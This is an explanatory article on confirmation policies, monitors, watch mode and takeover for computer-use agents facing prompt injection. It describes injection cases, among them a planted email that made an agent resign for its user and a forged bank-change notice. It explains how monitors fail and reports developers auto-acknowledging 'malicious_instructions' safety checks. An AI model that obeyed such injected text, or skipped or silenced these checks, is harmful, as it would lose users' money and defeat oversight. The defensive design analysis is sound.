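# When computer-use agents should hand an on-screen request back to the user

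## Why an agent cannot always tell guidance from an attack

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Its user describes a task in ordinary language, such as ordering groceries, and the agent carries it out through the same buttons, menus and text fields that a person would use. This makes the agent very general, because it needs no special connection to the website. But it also creates a difficulty, because strangers wrote most of what the agent reads, and much of that text consists of instructions.

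Most instructions an agent sees on a page are harmless, and its task depends on them. This on-screen guidance, such as "Enter your customer number" or "accept the terms to continue", is text or controls that tell whoever is using the page what to do next. A few instructions come from attackers who want the agent to do something its user never asked for.

OpenAI released its first computer-use agent, Operator, to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. It moved Operator's core functions into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). By the end of that year, OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, had an agent mode too. None of the three is still available. OpenAI introduced their successor, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026, and since October a Chrome extension has let it act in the user's own tabs, according to OKDiario's *ChatGPT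 ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026). Rival agents include Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Microsoft's Browse with Copilot and Perplexity's Comet, according to Quick Online Tips' *Best AI Agents* (2026).

### How page text reaches the model

These products run the same basic cycle. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, divides it into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot, works out the next step taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats this until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

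In Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the model acts on the computer only through a program written by the developer. The program sends the model the user's request, and the model replies with the actions to perform. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop, and the model replies with a left click at pixel coordinates (512, 742) and a request for a screenshot. The program performs the click, captures the screen and sends the image back, and the model replies with its next actions. This cycle, which Anthropic calls the agent loop, repeats without any input from the user. One reply can contain enough actions to complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic tells developers who want a human check to place it before each action.

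The user's request and every screenshot enter the same context, the accumulated input the model uses to work out what to do. The software labels the request as a user's message and the screenshot as a tool result, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes this research under the name Instruction Hierarchy. But the model learns this ranking in training and can fail to follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

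OpenAI has defined prompt injection in two slightly different ways. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for Operator, defines it as a scenario in which a model mistakenly follows untrusted instructions somewhere in its input, which includes only successful attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also includes attempts. The later usage is more useful because it covers injections that the agent spots. In this sense, an injection consists of instructions that an attacker places in content the agent reads, meant to make it act against the user's wishes. Silent compliance occurs when the agent follows those instructions without asking or telling the user.

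OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates how harmful silent compliance can be. An automated attacker, which OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in its own browser agent, planted an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

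Sending the resignation was a dreadful mistake, but it is easy to explain, because resigning is not part of writing an out-of-office message. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task, uses the rule that untrusted content may supply information and guidance for the task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. An agent that applied this rule reliably would not have sent the resignation. Cases are harder when nobody can tell from the page whether an instruction departs from the task.

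### The water bill

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to pay a 180-dollar water bill. The agent opens the payment page and finds a notice that the company's bank details have changed, the old account no longer accepts payments, and customers must add a new payee with the account number provided.

Companies do change banks, and this is roughly how they announce it. A thief who had tampered with the page, or had lured the agent to a copy of it, would use the same words because customers are used to obeying them. The rule from *On Task, Off Track* doesn't help here, because adding the payee is part of paying the bill if the notice is genuine and a costly departure from the task if it is forged.

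The agent can obey the notice, ignore it or ask the user. Obeying a forged notice sends 180 dollars to a thief, and if the agent saves the new payee, next month's payment may go to the thief too. The Operator system card gives a large transfer to the wrong party as its example of a severe mistake. OpenAI avoided this risk by having Operator decline all banking transactions, but a product that people buy to pay their bills can't do that.

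An agent that ignores the notice will pay the old account. If the company really has changed accounts, the money comes back or goes astray and a real bill stays unpaid. An agent also can't ignore every on-screen instruction. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of command-line agents, starts from the observation that they must often follow cues in files and tool outputs to finish the job. In its experiments, some agents completed the user's task but also carried out unrelated instructions they came across. They lacked selectivity, which a blanket refusal to follow instructions does not provide. Silently ignoring a forged notice also leaves the user unaware that somebody tried to steal from them.

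Asking takes the user's time, and it works only if the user can work out the right answer. For example, a user could compare the account number with the one on last month's bill, or settle the matter with a five-minute call to the company. A user who doesn't have the bill and isn't willing to call will guess.

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that one such notice in ten is a fraud, that obeying a fraud loses the whole 180 dollars, and that paying the old account after a genuine change leads to a returned payment and a late fee of 15 dollars. The average losses are then:

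- obeying: 0.1 × 180 = 18 dollars
- ignoring: 0.9 × 15 = 13.50 dollars
- asking a user who always knows the answer: only the cost of the interruption
- asking a user who is right half the time, whichever way the truth lies: 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 13.50 = 15.75 dollars, plus the interruption

Asking a well-informed user is worthwhile as long as the interruption costs less than 13.50 dollars. If the user guesses, asking is worse than silently ignoring the notice, even if the interruption costs nothing. If the user approves everything, the result is as bad as with the obedient agent, plus the cost of the interruption.

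Obeying the notices loses less money on average than ignoring them when fraud is rare. If only one notice in a hundred is fraudulent, obeying loses 1.80 dollars on average and ignoring loses 14.85. But obeying would also make fraud more common, because thieves would soon learn that a popular agent follows any on-page instruction to add a payee, and they would write more notices.

### Why better detection leaves some cases open

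Developers have built several kinds of detector for such attacks. Anthropic runs classifiers over what the computer-use tools return, including screenshots. When the classifiers flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. That is the right check for the resignation email, but it can't settle the water bill, because the notice did not come from the user whether it is genuine or fake. The check may still prompt a useful question if someone is there to answer. Anthropic concedes that the protection suits some uses poorly, such as those with no human in the loop.

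An injection monitor, a separate classifier that examines what the agent sees, faces the same problem. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) follows written rules, one of which clears any benign instruction that is necessary for the user's task. Another, used for only one benchmark, clears content from the source that the task names, so if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email do not count as injection. These rules are sensible, because without something like them a monitor would keep stopping the agent over ordinary guidance. But they would also justify passing the payee notice, which appears on what looks like the water company's page and is presented as a required step in paying.

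Telling an agent that it must first do one thing in order to do another is a known attack pattern. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests agents against a suite of injections that all use this pattern, where the first task is the attacker's goal and the second is the user's. It also found that models were recognising the injections by the word "ATTENTION" in capitals. A detector that relies on such a cue scores well until attackers drop it. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, which suggests that attackers have been dropping such cues. It describes a 2025 attack that was a friendly office email about restructuring materials, with a list of action items. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and regular do not usually catch such messages. OpenAI compares identifying them to detecting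 a lie, "often without necessary context".

The user can supply some of that context in the request. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* uses prompts at three levels of detail. A specific prompt gives both the procedure and the value, so the agent hardly needs the screen. A loose prompt, which the paper calls the most realistic, describes what the user wants well enough for the agent to check the screen against it, such as a request for a package that prints coloured text in the Python terminal. A generic prompt asks only for the package discussed in some thread, so any package the thread names will fit. The water-bill request mixes these levels, because it states the amount but leaves the agent to find out from the page where to send the money. A page that demanded 900 dollars would therefore stand out. If the user had also typed the account number, the agent would have noticed the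 conflict but still not known which number was out of date.

Suppose a payment page looks identical on two days, but the company posted the notice on one day and a thief posted it on the other. A detector that uses only the request and the screen must return the same verdict both times, so it will be wrong on one of the days. A more accurate detector would have the same problem, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

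An agent can look beyond the suspicious page, for example by finding an earlier bill in the user's email or by visiting the company's website through a route that does not start from that page. These checks will settle many cases, probably most of the easy ones. They fail when the agent has no access to an independent record, or when the attacker has compromised that record too. They also fail when the deciding information was never on a screen, such as a paper letter from the company or an agreement that the landlord would pay the bill.

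The Operator system card describes a real case in which a user asked the agent to check email. The inbox held a message, apparently from the user, with a link to a survey that the user had supposedly asked the agent to complete. The agent asked whether to go ahead. OpenAI correctly presents this as an injection that its safeguards stopped, but people do send themselves reminders. The user knew at once whether this message was one, but the agent had no sure way to find out.

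OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human can, and if it does, it should not refer doubts to the user that intelligence alone can resolve. But the user may know a fact that the agent lacks, and only the user can give permission. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers never to treat on-screen instructions as permission, however urgent they look, and to have the agent stop and ask when it meets what looks like an injection or an unexpected warning. Under this guidance, the agent may learn from the notice that a new account exists, but it needs the user's authorisation to make a payment to it.

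A hand-back is any point at which the agent stops and leaves a decision or an action to the user. It takes three main forms. A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve or reject one pending action, such as the payment to the new account. Supervised operation, which OpenAI calls watch mode, lets the agent continue only while the user is present and watching. In a takeover, the user operates the browser for some steps, such as typing a password, and then returns control to the agent.

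## Deciding what should make the agent stop

A product that hands decisions back to its user needs a confirmation policy, a set of written rules for which actions need the user's approval and when. Each rule needs a trigger, a condition that the agent or the software around it can check during the task. The published policies use four triggers: the consequence of the next action, where the agent is working, suspicious content on the screen, and a mismatch between a request on the page and the user's task.

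### The triggers and the water bill

A consequence trigger stops the agent when its next action could do serious harm or would be hard to undo. Its big advantage is that nobody has to judge whether the page is trustworthy. A bank transfer of 180 dollars is hard to reverse whether it goes to the water company or to a thief, so the agent asks the user in both cases. But this means the agent asks about every ordinary payment too. A user who pays ten bills a month would answer 120 questions a year, of which perhaps one would involve a changed account.

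That one question may also come too late to help. If the agent saves the new payee without asking and stops only at the payment, the user sees a request to send 180 dollars to a payee called the water company, which looks just like last month's request. A policy for paying bills should therefore treat saving a payee as a separate consequential action.

A place trigger fires on certain kinds of website, typically email and banking, where a mistake is likely to do more harm. It is easy to build because software can compare the page's address with a list, and no wording on the page will change the result. But it is crude, because it fires on a bank's website whether the user asked the agent to make a payment or only to check the account balance. It also gives the user no reason to read the notice carefully. This is why OpenAI used it in Operator to start watch mode, which keeps the user present,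 and not to ask a particular question.

The injection monitor handles suspicious content. When Operator's monitor detected a possible injection on the screen, it paused execution and the user saw a warning. OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as few attacks as possible and accepted some false alarms, about one for every 300 harmless screens in its own test. Because the monitor is separate from the agent, text that has fooled the agent still has to get past a second model, and OpenAI can update the monitor without retraining the agent. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI improved the monitor within a day.

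Such a monitor would probably miss the payee notice. But a content trigger can cover more than attacks. OpenAI's advice to stop at unexpected warnings applies to the notice whether it is genuine or forged, so the agent could raise it with the user without first deciding that it is fraudulent.

A mismatch trigger compares the on-screen request with what the user asked for. It would have caught the resignation email, but a vague comparison can't determine whether the agent should stop at the water bill, where adding a payee may be part of the task. It is better to check whether the user has ever paid this account or supplied its number. The new account fails that test even if the notice is genuine, and the agent then asks about the one fact the user may be able to check.

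OpenAI gives a small example of such a narrow rule. The agent must create a visitor badge for someone named Mira, and the application approves only typing "Mira" into the name field and clicking the button that creates the badge. It rejects every other action, however persuasive the text on the page is. Few tasks are this predictable, though. When a user asks an agent to plan a holiday, the developer can't list the permitted keystrokes in advance, so a model has to judge which actions fit the task, and it can be misled by what is on the page.

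For bill payments, the best single rule is probably to stop before any payment to an account the user hasn't paid before. It combines a consequence (the payment) with a mismatch (the new account), and it would interrupt most users a few times a year. A product that handles a wider range of tasks needs at least consequence triggers, because they work even when the agent has completely misjudged the page. Its designers can add the other triggers where a particular danger justifies asking the user more questions or better-informed ones.

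### How OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions

Before launching Operator, OpenAI reviewed the tasks users might set and the actions the model might take to complete them. Buying a pair of shoes is a task, and its actions include searching for shoes, opening the checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI categorised both tasks and actions by the harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse a bad result.

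Operator therefore handled tasks in three ways. It could take low-risk actions, such as searching for the shoes, without asking. It had to ask before actions like completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks completely, including stock trades and banking transactions, so it would have refused the water bill task before reaching the notice.

It helps to rate actions separately from tasks. Almost every step in buying shoes is harmless, so a policy that rated only the task would either require supervision of all the browsing or allow the purchase without any. With a rating for each action, the agent can browse alone and stop once, at the payment.

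OpenAI also had some evidence about which mistakes to expect. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have put eight of them right within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
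- a wrong item in a food order

A hundred prompts is a small sample, but the list shows how hard it is to write a consequence trigger. Anyone drafting a policy would think of sent emails and purchases, but it is less clear whether removing a label counts as deleting data, or whether a medication reminder is a medical matter or a calendar entry. Whoever applies the policy has to decide such cases, which in Operator's case was the model.

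### From speed bumps to a defence against injection

No attacker was involved in those 13 errors. OpenAI introduced confirmations mainly so that users could catch the model's own mistakes before they took effect. For prompt injection, it relied first on training and the monitor, but said the measures against mistakes would still apply during an attack, "serving as speed bumps for potential attackers".

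Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) listed user confirmations among the mitigations for prompt injection, alongside training and automated monitors. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) was calling confirmation before irreversible actions "the single most effective mitigation against prompt injection". Anthropic gives no measurement to support this claim, so it is best read as the judgement of a company with long experience of attacking its own products.

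There is a good argument for having the agent ask the user to confirm consequential actions. Most attackers want money, data or access, and the agent can give them these only through such an action. The confirmation works even if the injection is new and every detector misses it.

The argument is weakened, however, by the fact that the model itself decides when to ask in these products. An injection that convinces the model that a payment is authorised may also convince it that the payment needs no confirmation, so a confirmation protects against a deceived model to the extent that something other than the model enforces it. OpenAI treats this as a separate risk, that the agent "fails to get user confirmation when it should", and part of its response is watch mode, which doesn't depend on the model deciding to ask.

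### Where the rules live

Developers can put a confirmation policy in the model's training, in the messages the model receives with each task, or in the program that carries out the model's actions.

OpenAI's early agents used the first of these, with a single policy trained into the model. The company changed this with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to follow whatever confirmation policy it receives. OpenAI writes a platform policy for high-risk actions, and developers can add their own policy in the developer message, the standing instructions that an application sends with the user's request. In OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy, both policies rank above anything on a web page.

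The most important gain is that OpenAI can change the rules faster. If it discovers that its policy misses a dangerous kind of action, it can edit a paragraph of text, whereas changing a trained-in rule takes more training. Developers can also adapt the rules to their own use. A hospital may want the agent to ask before every message to a patient, while a company testing its own website on invented data may want it to ask hardly at all. Needless questions are a fault too, and OpenAI now includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its evaluations of deceptive behaviour. The new arrangement would also let users set stricter rules for themselves, but OpenAI did not offer this at launch.

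The same flexibility lets a developer remove protection. Someone preparing a demonstration may tell the model to stop asking questions and then forget to remove the instruction. A more careful developer may write a sensible list but leave out the action that matters, such as saving a payee. The platform policy should still cover high-risk actions in both cases. But OpenAI doesn't list those actions in its account of the change, so a developer who relies on the policy is partly guessing about what it covers.

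OpenAI's advice to developers has since moved towards the third location. An earlier version of its guide, *Computer use*, asked developers to treat the confirmation policy as part of product design and offered paragraphs to paste into the agent's instructions. The current version keeps those paragraphs but adds that they complement controls in the application and do not replace them. The application should check permissions before it executes anything, because "the model's request to act is not user permission". If the model sends several actions together, the application should run them only up to the first one that needs confirmation.

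Deciding what should make the agent stop is harder when the model writes code, the method OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model. Instead of single clicks, the model sends a short program, which can fill in a form, submit it and move on to the next page. OpenAI's sample asks the user to approve each program before it runs, which OpenAI calls a conservative demonstration. A developer who removes that prompt must build permission checks into the functions the program calls, or no check will remain outside the model.

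Even a correct approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In another sample, the application approves a click on a particular control, then checks the control's position again just before clicking, because OpenAI warns that the page may have changed. The same problem arises with the water bill if the page can replace the account number after the user approves it. The application should store the approved number and refuse to pay any other.

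### What counts as permission in OpenAI's guide

The guide's central rule, in the earlier version's words, is "Only direct instructions from the user count as permission". What the user types counts as a valid instruction even if it is risky. The guide excludes on-screen text, emails, calendar invitations and other third-party material, even when the user supplies it. If the user pastes in a letter from the water company requesting payment to a new account, the agent does not have permission to pay unless the user adds something like "pay the account in this letter".

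OpenAI then sorts actions into three levels:

| What the agent must do | Actions |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser or website safety barrier, such as a warning about an insecure connection |
| Ask immediately before acting, every time | Deleting data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access; solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots; installing or running newly downloaded software; sending, posting or submitting anything on the user's behalf; subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing; financial transactions; changing system settings; medical-care actions |
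| Go ahead if the original request explicitly allows it, and otherwise ask | Signing in to a website that the user named; granting permissions that the browser requests; getting through age checks; clicking past a site's "are you sure?" warnings; uploading, moving or renaming files; entering code that the model wrote; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

Harm and reversibility explain much of this table, but not all of it. The agent must always ask before unsubscribing, which a user can undo in seconds, but earlier permission is enough for uploading a file, which nobody can recall once a stranger has copied it. OpenAI doesn't give its reasons, but perhaps people who ask for an upload usually know which file they mean, while an agent clearing out an inbox might unsubscribe from things the user never thought about.

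Some entries imply that the agent should stop when it finds a mismatch. For example, earlier permission to log in covers "a site the user asked to visit", so it doesn't cover a copy of that site that the agent reached through a link. The agent still has to notice that it is on a copy.

The guide says the agent should do as much safe work as possible and ask immediately before the risky action, when it knows the amount, the recipient or the exact text. With sensitive data, the agent has to ask earlier, before typing it into a form, because OpenAI counts typing such data as transmitting it. This is a sensible precaution, since a web page can read what someone types before anyone submits the form.

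Under these rules, the agent paying the water bill should stop and ask the user when it sees the notice, because the notice is an unexpected warning. If the user confirms that the company has changed banks, the agent still has to ask before it pays, since the original request to pay the bill doesn't count as approval of the transaction. OpenAI allows the agent to group risky actions in one confirmation when they are imminent and well defined, so the second question can cover both the new payee and the payment. It should not cover next month's bill, because the agent doesn't yet know what that will involve.

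### Anthropic's broader rules

Anthropic gives developers principles rather than lists like OpenAI's. It has advised them to have a person confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences and anything that requires affirmative consent. Its examples are accepting cookies, completing financial transactions and agreeing to terms of service. In its best-practice article, it instead names irreversible actions, such as submitting forms, making purchases, sending messages and modifying data.

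The two companies agree about payments and messages but differ most over consent. Accepting cookies rarely hurts anyone, so a rule based only on consequences would ignore it, and it doesn't appear in OpenAI's lists. Anthropic includes it because agreeing to something is the user's decision. The principle is reasonable, but an agent that followed it literally would interrupt the user on many European websites. "Submitting forms" has the same difficulty, since a search box is technically a form. A developer who adopts Anthropic's wording therefore has to decide which agreements and forms should make the agent stop. With OpenAI's lists, the risk is that the developer may not think to check for actions they omit.

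Anthropic has also changed what happens when its classifiers detect a possible injection. In the earlier wording of *Computer use*, the classifiers steered the model to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. In the current documentation, the model instead checks where the instruction came from. This will spare users some unnecessary questions, since the model can often tell whether the instruction came from the user by rereading the user's request. But handing back to the user, which used to be certain, now depends on what the model concludes. Operator's monitor stopped the agent regardless of the agent's own conclusion.

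Developers can also lose this layer of defence without noticing. The classifiers run automatically with Anthropic's official computer-use tool, but in May 2026 Anthropic warned that they did not run for developers who had defined their own screenshot and click tools. Users of such a product might not notice that the classifiers are missing.

### How a safety check returns control to the application

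*Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that supplies browsers for agents, describes how OpenAI's programming interface can interrupt an agent. When a planned action looks sensitive, the interface can attach one or more pending safety checks to it, each with an identifier. The action does not take effect until the application sends the identifiers back as acknowledged. Before acknowledging them, the application can show the warning to a person and wait for an answer.

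Snapdo's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use Safety Checklist for Repeatable Agent Runs*, a third-party guide, mentions checks for malicious instructions, irrelevant domains and sensitive domains. These correspond closely to three of the triggers above: suspicious content, a mismatch with the task, and the place. The checks don't cover the consequence of an action, which is handled mostly by the model's own confirmations.

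The weakness is that the interface can't identify who acknowledged a check. Steel's starter code acknowledges every check automatically, and Steel tells developers to turn this off in real products and have a person approve each one. The setting is convenient for a first experiment, but anyone who copies the code without reading that instruction will ship an agent that acknowledges every warning without a person's approval.

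Some developers want their agents to continue past safety checks. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer running an agent on Windows kept getting an error about an unacknowledged check and asked how to make the agent ignore it and continue. A later check carried the code "malicious_instructions", and the developer asked how to acknowledge that one too. This reaction is understandable, because the warning appeared as a programming error, and programmers are used to getting rid of those.

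Requests for confirmation can also appear in the model's output without a formal safety check. In another thread, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer reported that the model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user while the list of pending checks was empty. The application got stuck because it had nothing to acknowledge, and repeating the request ended the task as though it were complete. An application therefore has to handle both formal checks and ordinary questions in the model's reply. OpenAI now tells developers to show the user any question the model returns instead of an action.

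OpenAI's current sample has a safer default than Steel's. It stops the run when checks are pending, and OpenAI advises adding a human approval step only when the application can handle one. If a developer changes nothing, the agent will halt too often, but users will complain about that, and they are much less likely to complain about warnings they never saw.

### When every step looks harmless

Consequence triggers usually evaluate one action at a time, based on how bad it would be and how easily somebody could undo it. But the harm an action does can depend on what came before it, so a sequence can be harmful even if every step is below the threshold.

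An agent can cause harm through steps that each seem safe, even without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the desktop, and the agent moves some tax papers into a folder that the computer empties at the end of each month. Moving files is easy to reverse, and the user's request covers it. The rule about deletion doesn't apply because the agent never deletes anything, but a few weeks later the papers are gone. An attacker who knows the policy can also look for a way to reach their goal without any single step requiring the agent to ask the user.

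A partial answer is to classify some innocent-looking steps by what they can lead to. OpenAI, for example, counts typing sensitive data as transmission, and it applies the same rule to opening a web address that contains such data, even though opening a page is usually routine. Such rules are clear and easy to apply, but each covers only a risk that someone has already thought of.

Another approach makes the policy depend on what the agent has already done in the task. In a simple version of this, once ChatGPT agent was working in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, OpenAI kept watch mode on "for the rest of the trajectory", even on harmless pages. A finer version would record what the agent has read and changed, and require approval for later steps that could expose that information or compound those changes. This would catch more, but it would also ask the user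 to approve actions that look trivial, and the agent would have to explain the history for the user to see any reason to refuse.

Developers can also make some sequences impossible. Anthropic recommends giving the agent only the abilities its work requires, so an agent that never needs to send email should have no email client. OpenAI recommends a list of permitted sites and actions, and limits on steps, time or cost. An agent that pays household bills could have access only to the user's bank and the websites of six utility companies, with a monthly spending limit. Any sequence that needs a missing permission then fails, even if nobody has recognised it as dangerous. These restrictions don't protect against the forged notice on the water company's own page, because the agent already has all the permissions it needs to pay a thief.

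## Choosing between a question, supervised operation and takeover

A trigger determines only that the agent should stop. The designer must also decide what the user does next, and the options take very different amounts of the user's time and effort. Answering a confirmation prompt takes a few seconds if the user knows the answer. A takeover makes the user do part of the work, and watch mode keeps the user at the screen for as long as the agent is on a sensitive site. The agent can also abandon the step or the whole task and report why, which takes almost none of the user's time but leaves the work unfinished.

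An agent can stop at the right moment and still fail to protect the user if it involves them in the wrong way. For example, a user who has to supervise an agent for half an hour may look away during the minute when their attention is needed.

### Asking and waiting for an answer

When Operator reached an action that needed approval, it prepared the action, stopped before the final click and asked the user in the chat. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants to delete every email with a certain label. The agent selects the emails and asks whether to delete them, so the user can check the selection before answering. ChatGPT agent worked in much the same way, and OpenAI noted that the user could also correct a mistake or redirect the agent at this point. A reply in words is more useful than a click on "yes" or "no" because it can give the agent information it lacked.

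A question is the wrong way for an agent to obtain a password, because whatever the user types in reply becomes part of the model's input. Nor does a question hide anything on the page, which the agent has already seen.

The user may be away from the computer when the agent asks a question. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work can operate a browser on a remote computer and continue after the user has left the conversation or turned off their phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The user may therefore find the question hours later, while away from home and without the water bill they need to answer it. The delay does little harm for most tasks, but it could make a bill payment late.

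A designer also has to decide what the agent does if the user never answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex, the company's coding agent, while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user on consequential decisions.

If the user doesn't answer a question about the colour of a chart, the model can reasonably choose one itself. This approach is riskier when the model has to decide which questions it can safely answer for the user. It may treat "Has the water company changed banks?" as one of them and take the answer from the notice that prompted the question. The application should therefore hold any payment until the user explicitly approves it, and treat silence as a refusal.

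### Watching the agent work

In watch mode, the user supervised Operator without having to answer a specific question. On certain websites, such as email services, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or left the page. The user saw a warning and could resume the task after coming back. Operator could see everything on the site throughout, because watch mode was meant to let the user observe the agent, not to hide information from it.

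OpenAI had good reason to keep watch mode on for the rest of a ChatGPT agent session after the agent visited a sensitive site. An agent that leaves an inbox still has the emails in its context and could disclose them on a page that looks harmless. OpenAI's Atlas browser warned the user when a site was sensitive and paused the agent if the user switched to another tab.

OpenAI compared watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. A driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road, and watch mode has the same weakness. Software can detect an active tab or a recent mouse movement, but not whether the user has compared two account numbers. Even an attentive user has to notice the problem and stop the agent before its next click.

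Supervision also takes a lot of time. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Answering three questions during such a task, at 20 seconds each, would take the user one minute. Watching the whole task would take about 40 minutes, and many people would rather do the job themselves. A faster agent finishes sooner but leaves the user less time to catch each mistake.

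The page may no longer show everything the agent does. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes tools that a website can offer directly to ChatGPT, which may include functions that don't appear on the page. ChatGPT lists its use of these tools in the conversation, so a supervisor would have to read that list as well as watch the browser.

OpenAI appears to have dropped watch mode from its current products. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it said it might revisit the requirement as its other protections improved. It has since retired both that agent and its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave about a month's notice that Atlas's last day would be 9 August 2026. The browser had been out for less than a year (The Next Web, *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026).

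The cloud browser, by contrast, keeps working when the user leaves. OpenAI's guide to it describes website permissions, sign-ins and confirmations, but no requirement to watch. On a Mac, Codex users can turn on what OpenAI calls locked use, which lets the agent operate desktop applications after the computer has locked. The desktop app's built-in browser shows the user and ChatGPT the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Users can supervise the agent there, but the guide doesn't require it.

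Most customers want to delegate a task without having to watch the agent do it. But without watch mode, automated checks have to do more to catch an agent that fails to ask the user.

### Taking over the browser

When a task required a login, ChatGPT agent paused and prompted the user to take control of its browser, which ran on a remote computer. The user chose "Take over browser" from a menu, typed the password and then returned control. OpenAI took no screenshots while the user was in control, so the password never reached the model. The agent then tried to continue where it had stopped, although it sometimes had to restart the run or prompt the user to take over again.

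The cloud browser handles most logins with a separate sign-in form. The task pauses while the user enters a username and password, which the form sends directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. ChatGPT still asks the user to take full control when it gets stuck, and the user can take control at any other time by requesting a link that opens the remote browser on a phone or computer.

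Both methods keep the password out of the model's context, so a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it. But the agent stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires or the user clears the site's data, and an attacker who misleads the agent during that time doesn't need the password. A cautious user can clear the data after each sensitive task, but will then have to sign in again next time. Users also need to check what they leave on the screen when they hand back control, because the agent's next screenshot will include it.

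Takeover gives much weaker protection when the agent is on the wrong page. Suppose an injected link has led the agent to a thief's copy of the water company's website. The agent correctly hands control to the user at the login page. The user types the password, which goes straight to the thief even though the model never sees it.

The hand-back may even make this mistake more likely. A person who visits the water company's site without an agent often uses a bookmark. A user who takes over from an agent joins halfway through and may assume the agent has checked the address. Password managers normally offer a saved password only on the site where the user saved it, so an empty login box can be a useful warning. The cloud browser doesn't use the passwords saved in the user's own browser, so the user probably loses that warning.

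OpenAI has added a check for this danger. Before ChatGPT presents a sign-in request, a second model checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing (fake pages that steal passwords). The user can then see the website's address and a preview of the form, and inspect the live page before continuing. This is much better than a bare request to log in, but it won't help if a thief has tampered with the real website, because the address is still correct. And if the model misses a misspelled address, the user has to notice it.

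### Stopping with a report

Sometimes the agent shouldn't continue no matter what the user answers, or the user has no way to answer. The agent then stops and reports what it has done, what it found and what remains undone. Unlike a confirmation prompt, the report has no button for approving the action.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the agent from making purchases or other financial transactions, creating accounts and handling sensitive card data, whatever the user's settings. If a task requires one of these, the user has to take over for that step.

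Such lists change as developers gain confidence or receive complaints. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic also prohibited permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash. It now allows them if the agent first asks for and gets the user's explicit permission.

Anthropic's prohibition on "completing instructions from emails or web content" can't be applied literally, because an agent that followed no such instructions couldn't even fill in a form.

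Whether the agent asks or stops may also depend on whether a person is there to answer. OpenAI runs classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they interrupt a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, but an interrupted API task stops. This rule is reasonable for other products too, since a question is useless if it goes to a program that approves everything automatically.

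A report to the user can also help an attacker. Suppose Claude reads the forged notice on the water company's page, declines to pay, and tells the user that the company has a new account and that the 180 dollars should go there. Claude has obeyed the prohibition on payments, but the user may trust Claude's statement more than the notice itself and pay the thief by hand. The report should therefore attribute the claim to the page and say that the agent hasn't verified it.

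### Website permissions and approval modes

Users can change how often these products ask. Some settings control which websites or applications the agent may use, and others control how much it may do before it needs approval.

In the cloud browser, ChatGPT asks by default before it visits a new website. The user can switch to "Auto approve", which makes ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or to "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. The user can also allow or block individual sites. Under all of these settings, ChatGPT still asks for separate confirmation before a payment, a booking or another consequential action.

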